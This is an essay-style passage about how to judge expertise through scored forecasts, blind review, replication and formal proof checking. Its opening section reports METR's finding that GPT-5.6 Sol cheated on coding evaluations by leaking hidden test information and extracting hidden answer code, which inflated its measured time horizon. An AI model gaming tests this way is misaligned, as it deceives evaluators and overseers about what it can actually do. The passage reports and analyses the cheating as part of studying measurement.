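A model can also raise its score without doing a task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

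According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and the model cheated on some of them. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case the model submitted code that exposed information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

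The estimate depended enormously on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a test includes ten very long tasks, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate on these tasks is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluators leave out the four tasks where it cheated. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so reclassifying a few long tasks can change it a lot. In the real evaluation, excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long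 tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for a measure of honest work. But that may underestimate what the model could do, because it might have solved some tasks properly if it had found no loophole. Counting cheating as success has a worse problem, since finding the hidden answer to a task is no evidence that the model could do the task. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

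The result is an example of a mis-specified objective. The hidden tests are meant to check whether the model has done the task, but it found ways to pass them without doing it. Some of those ways took programming skill, just as the doctor needed diagnostic skill to choose easy patients. Anyone who read "270 hours" as a measure of what the model can do without cheating would hold a false belief. Still, one model's behaviour doesn't show that more able models cheat more, or that the rewards in its training caused the cheating. METR says that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

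METR couldn't resolve the question by analyzing the score further, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test results from OpenAI. From these, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

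## Scored forecasts: whether credentials and ability predict who is right

If people state their predictions in advance, researchers can count the correct ones as well as the mistakes, which they can't do with a collection of famous errors. Scored predictions can also help a layperson choose between two experts who disagree.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can have good reasons to trust one of two experts who disagree more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, how qualified people assess their competence (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

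Novices have trouble using experts' arguments, because they usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts that as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than she is.

Counting experts can mislead a novice if the experts copy one another. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. One expert's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and that of two independent experts has a ratio of 4. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the ratio stays at 2, because the second expert's agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the experts are. Goldman also assumes that people award credentials to candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs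 the awarders themselves accept, so a degree partly shows agreement with the awarders.

A novice can more easily discover what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Often both experts also have something to gain.

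Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because a novice can check it without understanding how the expert reached her answers. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repair worked. If an expert keeps giving correct answers to questions with many possible answers, luck becomes a poor explanation.

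Often there is no record to consult. A juror can't research the past performance of two expert witnesses, and some answers can't be checked until long after someone has to decide. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for others, especially people they have trained, though some experts are better teachers than others. A record on one kind of question is also weak evidence about other kinds. Linus Pauling's record in chemistry was superb, but it didn't make him right about vitamin C and cancer.

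### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now the most common way to score probability forecasts. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the difference. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

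Because the errors are squared, a forecaster expects her lowest, and therefore best, score when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 90 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81). If she exaggerates to 100 percent or hedges to 80 percent, it is 0.10.

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event she gave a 90 percent chance doesn't happen, she may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten she allowed for. Even ten forecasts aren't much evidence of her calibration. Suppose one person's 90 percent forecasts come true 90 percent of the time, and an overconfident person's come true only 70 percent of the time. If each makes ten independent forecasts, the well-calibrated person will get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time, and the overconfident one will get nine or ten right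 about 15 percent of the time. With a hundred forecasts each, the first will usually get between 84 and 96 right and the second between 61 and 79, so a scorer can tell them apart.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the score of an equally well calibrated forecaster who can distinguish wet days from dry ones.

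### Tetlock's political experts

Political commentators seldom make forecasts precise enough to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. In a study that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for probabilities instead. He collected about 29,000 predictions and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup.

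Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts Tetlock studied did worse than simple rules that predicted the recent past would continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Tetlock found that doctorates and years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy. Beyond a low minimum, knowledge of the subject increased experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

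Many people overstate the study's findings by citing it as proof that experts are no better than chance. The experts easily beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same topics. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had chosen questions on which experts disagree. Including questions on which experts agree and many laypeople are wrong would have made expertise look more valuable. Tetlock and colleagues add that the study gave the experts little incentive to do their best, since it had no public winners and promised anonymity.

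Thinking style separated the better forecasters from the worse ones. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to distinguish "hedgehogs", who explain as much as they can with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock used the probabilities each expert had stated earlier to calculate how far they should have moved under Bayes' rule. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that foxes moved about 59 percent of the required distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. If the rule required a drop from 80 to 50 percent, a typical fox would have dropped to about 62 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 74.

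The success of statistical rules raises the question of whether to consult experts at all. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues that certain forecasting models have beaten both expert judgment and rival models in hundreds of published forecasts. He builds such models himself, so a cautious novice would want someone else to score them. Models also need suitable data, and people still have to judge many events that have few precedents.

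### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament for teams of researchers. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The project recruited volunteers and scored their forecasts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. The average volunteer tried 121 of the 199 questions. The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30 on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2, compared with 0.53 for someone who always rated the possible answers equally likely.

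Because volunteers chose which questions to answer, a person could have improved her average by picking easy ones. The researchers therefore compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question. The table shows how strongly these adjusted scores correlated with various traits and conditions, with positive figures meaning greater accuracy:

| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
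|---|---|
| Intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Raven's matrices alone | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test alone | 0.15 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |

Fluid reasoning, which Raven's matrices test, did predict accuracy. The correlation was 0.22, which means that of two volunteers picked at random, the one who scored higher on the matrices would be more accurate about 57 percent of the time.

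That figure probably understates the value of intelligence in the wider population, where ability varies more. Every volunteer had a university degree, and their average score on the Cognitive Reflection Test was close to that of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found the numeracy test so easy that their scores hardly differed.

Open-minded thinking predicted accuracy less well than intelligence did. Mellers and colleagues also asked volunteers whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs, but the answers predicted accuracy even less well, and the researchers didn't find a significant effect. One question is a crude measure, but the result suggests that the contrast Tetlock found among professional experts may not identify good forecasters as well in other groups.

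The results for training and teams are better evidence of causes, because the researchers assigned volunteers to these conditions at random. The training taught people to look for comparable past events, average several estimates and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. If about half of the volunteers were in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that team members did better than people working alone by about 0.6 standard deviations. Volunteers one standard deviation above average in intelligence did better than those one standard deviation below by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

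The strong link between accuracy and the number of forecasts per question needs more caution, because a person who returns to a question a week before the deadline knows things that nobody knew at the start. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the benefit of frequent updating disappeared, as they had expected, but the other relationships remained strong. So more frequent revision doesn't fully explain why intelligent people made better forecasts.

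Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. Raven's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped less intelligent volunteers catch up, or the later questions may have differed in ways that made intelligence less useful.

A short track record was quite informative. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Volunteers had tried only about 15 of those questions on average. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups' scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. Fifteen questions are too few to measure one person's calibration precisely, but enough to show that the best group as a whole wasn't just lucky.

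The project also put the top 2 percent of forecasters each year into elite teams and called them "superforecasters". Tetlock and colleagues report that their scores didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as would be expected if the scores had been due to luck. The new teammates and the flattering title may have helped, and the researchers planned experiments to find out how much.

### Whether experts recognise the best among them

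People usually rely on reputation when they have no scored record. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested how well this works in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants described their experience to one another, then rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions about their field. They answered privately, discussed their answers as a group and answered again.

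The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, and in some workshops they formed these opinions after introductions of about a minute. More experienced people generally got higher ratings, and in some groups so did people with more publications or better qualifications.

These ratings were a poor guide to who gave accurate answers. Across the six workshops, the correlation between a person's rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the most accurate experts is to test them.

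That conclusion is slightly too strong for the data. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants and five to ten questions, so even a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. The average of the six correlations, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion, with higher-rated experts tending to be more accurate. Reputation may therefore have predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did among the volunteer forecasters, but that is still too weak a relationship to identify the best forecaster in a group.

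Discussion helped in every workshop. Afterwards, the average of the group's answers was usually at least as accurate as the answers its most highly rated member had given beforehand, and often much more accurate. In the one exception, the most highly rated person came second in accuracy and slightly beat the group.

### Weighting experts by a test

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to use experts' test results without choosing just one expert. Suppose engineers want to know how likely a dam is to fail. They first ask each expert about perhaps ten other quantities in the same field, whose true values the engineers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90 percent sure contains the true value.

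Cooke's method scores experts on their statistical accuracy and on how narrow their ranges are. Experts are statistically accurate here if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the true value and the true values fall evenly above and below their middle estimates. Narrowness counts because an expert could always be right by saying that a dam will last between a day and a million years. Each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too poor get no weight. The engineers then use these weights to combine the experts' answers about the dam.

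The simpler alternative is to count everyone equally, which lets opposite errors cancel out. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two methods using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them, but for this comparison they used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. That favours his method, because experts can score well partly by luck and then get extra weight on the same questions they were lucky on.

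Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and judged the results on the rest. On a score that combined accuracy and narrowness, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since Cooke's weights did somewhat worse on statistical accuracy alone. Whether the method is better thus depends partly on how much statistical accuracy someone is willing to give up for a more precise answer. It would be useful for people who didn't invent the method to repeat the comparison.

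### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as artificial intelligence, climate and nuclear war. Some questions asked how well AI systems would do on certain tests by 2025. The institute scored these forecasts in 2025, and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress:

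| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Subject experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on reading long passages (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The subject experts did better on all four questions, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped more here than a proven record in forecasting world politics. But neither group did well. On the olympiad question, the experts scored about 0.84 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and the superforecasters about 0.95. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

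These four questions are also less informative than they look, because language models improved faster than most people expected, and that helped settle all four. Someone who was too optimistic about AI in general would have scored well on every one. Across all the tournament's short-range questions, which covered many other subjects, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts.

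### What a forecasting record leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from short-range questions. Questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for 109 days on average, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent. A person who is good at these may have no special skill at predicting rare disasters or events fifty years away. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of the chance that humanity would die out by 2100, so we can't use those scores to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

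Slow feedback also makes it harder to become a good forecaster. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and can adjust her methods hundreds of times a year. Some political analysts never learn how accurate they were, because their forecasts are too vague to score. Analysts also face pressures that a Brier score doesn't measure. Mellers and colleagues describe how analysts become readier to raise alarms after critics blame them for missing an attack, and more reluctant after they are blamed for a false alarm.

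A good forecaster may also be unable to explain what she predicts. Tetlock and colleagues warn against assuming that the winners of forecasting tournaments will contribute the most to scientific knowledge. In 1957, for example, Ronald Fisher and Richard Doll could have stated how likely they thought it was that women's lung cancer rates would rise steeply over the following decades. Anyone could have scored their answers by the 1980s, but that was too late for many smokers. Someone who simply expected women's rates to follow men's would also have scored well, even without knowing whether cigarettes were the cause. Smokers needed to know the cause to decide whether to quit.

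## Checking the work itself: blind review, replication and proof

A forecaster's skill can take years to measure, but other people can often check a paper or a proof as soon as its author finishes it. Journals do this through peer review, in which researchers in the same field read a paper and advise the editor whether to publish it. But if the reviewers know who wrote the paper, they may judge the author rather than the paper.

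### A Nobel laureate's name on the paper

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an author's name affects reviewers. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Scholars had cited Smith's work about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. The two submitted their paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports.

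The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author. When these reviewers opened the paper, they saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name, depending on a random assignment:

| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

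The paper was the same apart from the name. The difference matters because this journal eventually publishes 93 percent of the papers it asks authors to revise.

A reviewer who can't check every step has some reason to trust a laureate more. But Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of whether the tables and figures were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. And an editor who knows Smith is eminent counts his reputation twice if it has also influenced the reviewers' advice. Huber and colleagues think it unlikely that reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since few would have known him and he never learned who they were. They suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person makes people judge everything else about that person more favourably.

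Smith's name swayed heavily cited reviewers about as much as it swayed others. Citations don't measure cognitive ability, but an editor would normally trust these reviewers to recognise good work.

The experiment used one paper in one field, and it doesn't show which reviewers were right. If the paper was excellent, Smith's name moved reviewers towards the correct judgment. Inoua's disadvantage shrank when his name was already in the invitation, because the people who then agreed to review were more lenient. His remaining disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage was.

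*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looked for a similar pattern in 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference contributed a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences chose their own rules, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the experiment's.

### What makes a check independent

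Hiding the author's name won't help a reviewer who shares the author's false premise. The requirements for an independent evaluation depend on how the error arose.

To catch a false premise, a checker usually needs data that the author didn't use. In March 2014, scientists working with the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole announced that they had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Their evidence was a pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light in the sky. Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern, and they had estimated the amount of dust partly from a slide that the Planck satellite team had shown at a talk.

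The Institute for Advanced Study's summer 2014 newsletter describes how the physicist Raphael Flauger came to suspect that the BICEP2 team had underestimated the effect of galactic dust on its signal. In September, the Planck team published measurements confirming this. Someone who had carefully repeated the BICEP2 analysis with the same slide of preliminary Planck data would have repeated the mistake.

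Flauger had worked on theories that allowed for a strong signal of this kind, and he had hoped that the discovery was real. That makes his doubts more impressive, but the satellite's measurements didn't depend on anyone's hopes.

Replication has the same limit. Repeating an experiment with new participants guards against a lucky result, but a replication that uses the original design keeps its flaws. Kelvin's calculation still makes the Earth far too young when it is redone with modern values, and Perry found the error only by questioning the assumptions. The Mayo Clinic doctors learned more about vitamin C by assigning patients at random than they would have by repeating Cameron's comparison.

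Blinding helps keep motives from influencing a judgment by hiding information that might make the person judging prefer one answer. A forensic psychologist could score an offender's file without knowing which side asked for the score. A scientist can write and test her analysis while the labels on the two groups are scrambled, so she can't stop checking as soon as the treatment looks effective.

When an author has worked toward a mis-specified objective, the checker needs a criterion that the author was not rewarded for meeting. If a hospital pays a clinic by its recovery rate, an auditor might compare its patients' health a year later with that of similar untreated patients. This works less well once the hospital starts paying for health after a year, because the clinic will then look for ways to raise that figure too. Software testers have the same problem, and it helps if they write new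 tests after the programmer has finished and don't give her access to them.

A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first adds nothing. If both would miss the same half of all serious flaws, half get past the pair, just as they would get past one reviewer. In practice, blind spots overlap only partly. Suppose 40 percent of serious flaws come from assumptions that everyone in a field shares, so no reviewer from the field notices them. Each of these reviewers also misses one in six of the other flaws, independently of her colleagues. An outsider who knows the subject less well, but doesn't share the field's assumptions, misses 70 percent of flaws of every kind.

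| Who reviews the work | Serious flaws that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer from the field | 50% |
| Two reviewers from the field | 42% |
| Ten reviewers from the field | 40% |
| One reviewer from the field and the outsider | 35% |

With these numbers, the outsider is a worse reviewer than anyone in the field, but adding her as a second reviewer helps more than adding nine more insiders.

Adding reviewers also doesn't cancel out a bias they share. At the rates in the Nobel experiment, two reviewers who saw Inoua's name would both recommend rejection about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for two who saw Smith's. Two matching reports would make an editor more confident, even though the same name had influenced both.

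### Expert review: Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Expert review is hardest when very few people understand the work and all of them already have opinions about it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which advises donors on where to give, had to decide how much to support the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on mathematical problems it considered important for making advanced AI safe. MIRI was outside mainstream academia, and its research often didn't belong to any established field.

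Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five best recent results and had people read them in detail. Four of the five concerned how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove or disprove. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, mainly to help judge how much progress the papers made. Four technical advisers, who knew more about AI risk, also judged whether the problems were worth solving.

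Most reviewers thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but the outside reviewer of one paper said that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI.

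MIRI had predicted this before the review, saying that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews provided almost no evidence about how much progress it had made. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 90 percent of the time by a group that had achieved little, and 30 percent of the time by one that had achieved a lot. An unimpressed verdict would then favour "little progress" by 3 to 1. But if the second figure was also close to 90 percent, as MIRI's prediction implied, the verdict would hardly favour either conclusion.

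MIRI deserves credit for writing the prediction down beforehand, but any group with weak results could make the same prediction, and it would usually come true. A fair test of MIRI's explanation is whether people who spend longer on the work think better of it, and the evidence on this was mixed. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and he and his colleagues remained unconvinced. But Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. He had worked with some of its researchers, so his opinion was better informed than the others' but less independent.

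Part of the disagreement was about whether anyone could make advanced AI safe without a better theory than machine learning then offered. MIRI doubted it. Reviewers could not settle this question by reading the papers, even if they verified every theorem. The advisers agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, led to transformative systems within 20 years.

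Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It cited its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work drawing attention to the problem, and the value of having people in the field who thought differently. MIRI (2016) announced the grant and said its plans for growth depended on continued support from other donors.

The next year, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. One important reason was a very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. This was the fifth of the results from 2016. No outside academic had reviewed it then, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy still doubted the research agenda as a whole, but now saw a stronger case that it might turn out to be very valuable.

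Open Philanthropy was right to reconsider when it had better evidence. But that evidence was largely one person's opinion, and the funder trusted him partly because other experts regarded him as outstanding. Expert review can make a decision depend less on the author's reputation, but whoever chooses the reviewers may still rely on reputation.

### Errors that stood for years in mathematics

Checking ought to be easier in mathematics, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to verify it. But Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found that experts often didn't verify proofs. He describes several cases in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, an essay in the same Institute for Advanced Study newsletter.

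In 1992 and 1993, Voevodsky wrote a paper that became part of the foundation for a new branch of geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own research. In 1999 and 2000, he lectured on it while another eminent mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a lemma, an intermediate result that the main proof relied on, was false. He proved a weaker version that was enough for every application and published the correction in 2006.

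He thought this happened because people rarely check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know are correct. An error may therefore survive longer if its author has a better reputation.

The other case lasted longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what they believed was a proof of an important idea. In 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson argued that their main result could not be true, but couldn't say where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky went on believing this until the autumn of 2013. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody publicly challenged them.

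Each of them had an able colleague to check his reasoning, but the colleague had helped write the proof and had the same reasons to think it correct. Simpson was independent and right, but his argument contradicted theirs, so one of the two had to contain a mistake, and readers couldn't easily tell which.

Such errors can spread, because proofs rely on earlier proofs. Voevodsky warned that as mathematics grew larger and more complex, there was "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes" (Quanta Magazine, 2015), and he turned to computers for help.

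### What a proof checker verifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language. The author has to state every definition precisely and justify every step by a rule of logic or by a result the program has already checked. The program rejects any step that doesn't follow. Authors can use any method to find the steps, including a language model, since only the small part of the program that does the final checking has to be reliable.

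Mathematicians who use Lean, the best-known system today, add their results to a shared library so that later authors don't have to prove them again. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians value Lean most for letting them work with people they have never met. They can rely on a stranger's contribution without knowing how able she is, because Lean has checked it.

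A proof checker establishes that an argument is valid, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant to prove. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. If someone uses Lean to prove that 1/x = 0 has a solution, it will accept x = 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definitions, but most people who asked the question would have meant something else. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the same warning about research mathematics, where a mistranslated statement can leave the author with a true theorem that doesn't answer her question.

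Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, because a theorem that takes one line to state may take two hundred pages to prove. But the definitions can also be long, and a mathematician who misunderstands the problem may approve the wrong statement. Programs also cannot determine whether the theorem is worth proving.

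### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The company sorted them into 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

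A day later, the company withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one manuscript contained a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim.

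We can't infer much about how many errors remain from three withdrawals out of 722, because mathematicians had had only a day to look for them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a formal proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

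How OpenAI chose the manuscripts also matters. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Suppose the model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2 percent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 convincing proofs, about a fifth, are wrong, even though the model rarely produces a convincing wrong proof. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well, which would help outsiders estimate how often this happens.

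Selection doesn't matter in the same way for the results with formal proofs. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve. This is a good reason to treat the results with and without formal proofs separately. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

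OpenAI had also consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. A reader who saw the group's name in the announcement might easily have thought it had endorsed them.

Reputation also affected how people treated the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians read them because they came from OpenAI, whose model had become known the month before for a claimed solution to a famous problem. A well-known name can be a sensible reason to look at work, as long as people don't also treat it as a reason to believe the result.

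### Judges who already know the problem

Formal proof is seldom possible outside mathematics and some kinds of software. Another way to check work is to find judges who have already worked on the same question. Suppose researchers have spent months on a machine learning question and have not yet published their answer. Someone gives the same question to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs by itself over a long period. The agent does all the engineering and writes a paper, and the researchers review it.

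Someone who saw only the finished code might assume the research was good too. The researchers can judge better because they have already worked out what would count as an answer.

Reviewers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it, and may judge a paper more harshly if they know an AI agent wrote it. The organiser could mix the agent's paper with papers by people and hide who wrote each one. The organiser could also ask researchers who have not worked on the question for a second opinion, in case the first reviewers share a blind spot.

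The mathematicians who wrote the ten research problems in First Proof had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review. The mathematicians who wrote a problem can check a proof more easily than other people can, because they know at least one route to the answer and where the difficulties lie. But this check works only for questions that somebody has already answered, and what people most want from an able researcher or a powerful model is new results.

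### Objections to relying on checks

Reviewers often disagree with one another. Even when the finance paper carried no name, 48 percent of reviewers wanted to reject it, so two reviewers picked at random would have disagreed on rejection about half the time. That figure comes from a single paper, which may have been close to the borderline. Reviewers could split evenly on a paper like that and still agree about very good and very bad ones. Where their errors are independent, averaging more reviews also gives a more reliable result.

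Reviewers also miss errors, as participants in the seminars on Voevodsky's paper did for years. A favourable review is therefore much weaker evidence than a formal proof, and people who describe a paper as "peer-reviewed" often claim too much for it. Finding out what the reviewers checked helps to avoid this mistake. A result is more credible if a reviewer has rerun the analysis on the raw data than if a reviewer found the paper well argued.

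If reviewers dislike new ideas, checking would protect established errors from the people most likely to correct them. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined peer review at 49 journals and found no strong relationship between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended, except at physics journals, where reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and, in other respects, conventional. This is reassuring, but researchers may not submit their strangest ideas to journals at all. It also helps to ask reviewers narrow questions, because a person who thinks an idea is absurd can still say whether the third step of an argument follows from the second, or whether a new measurement agrees with the prediction.

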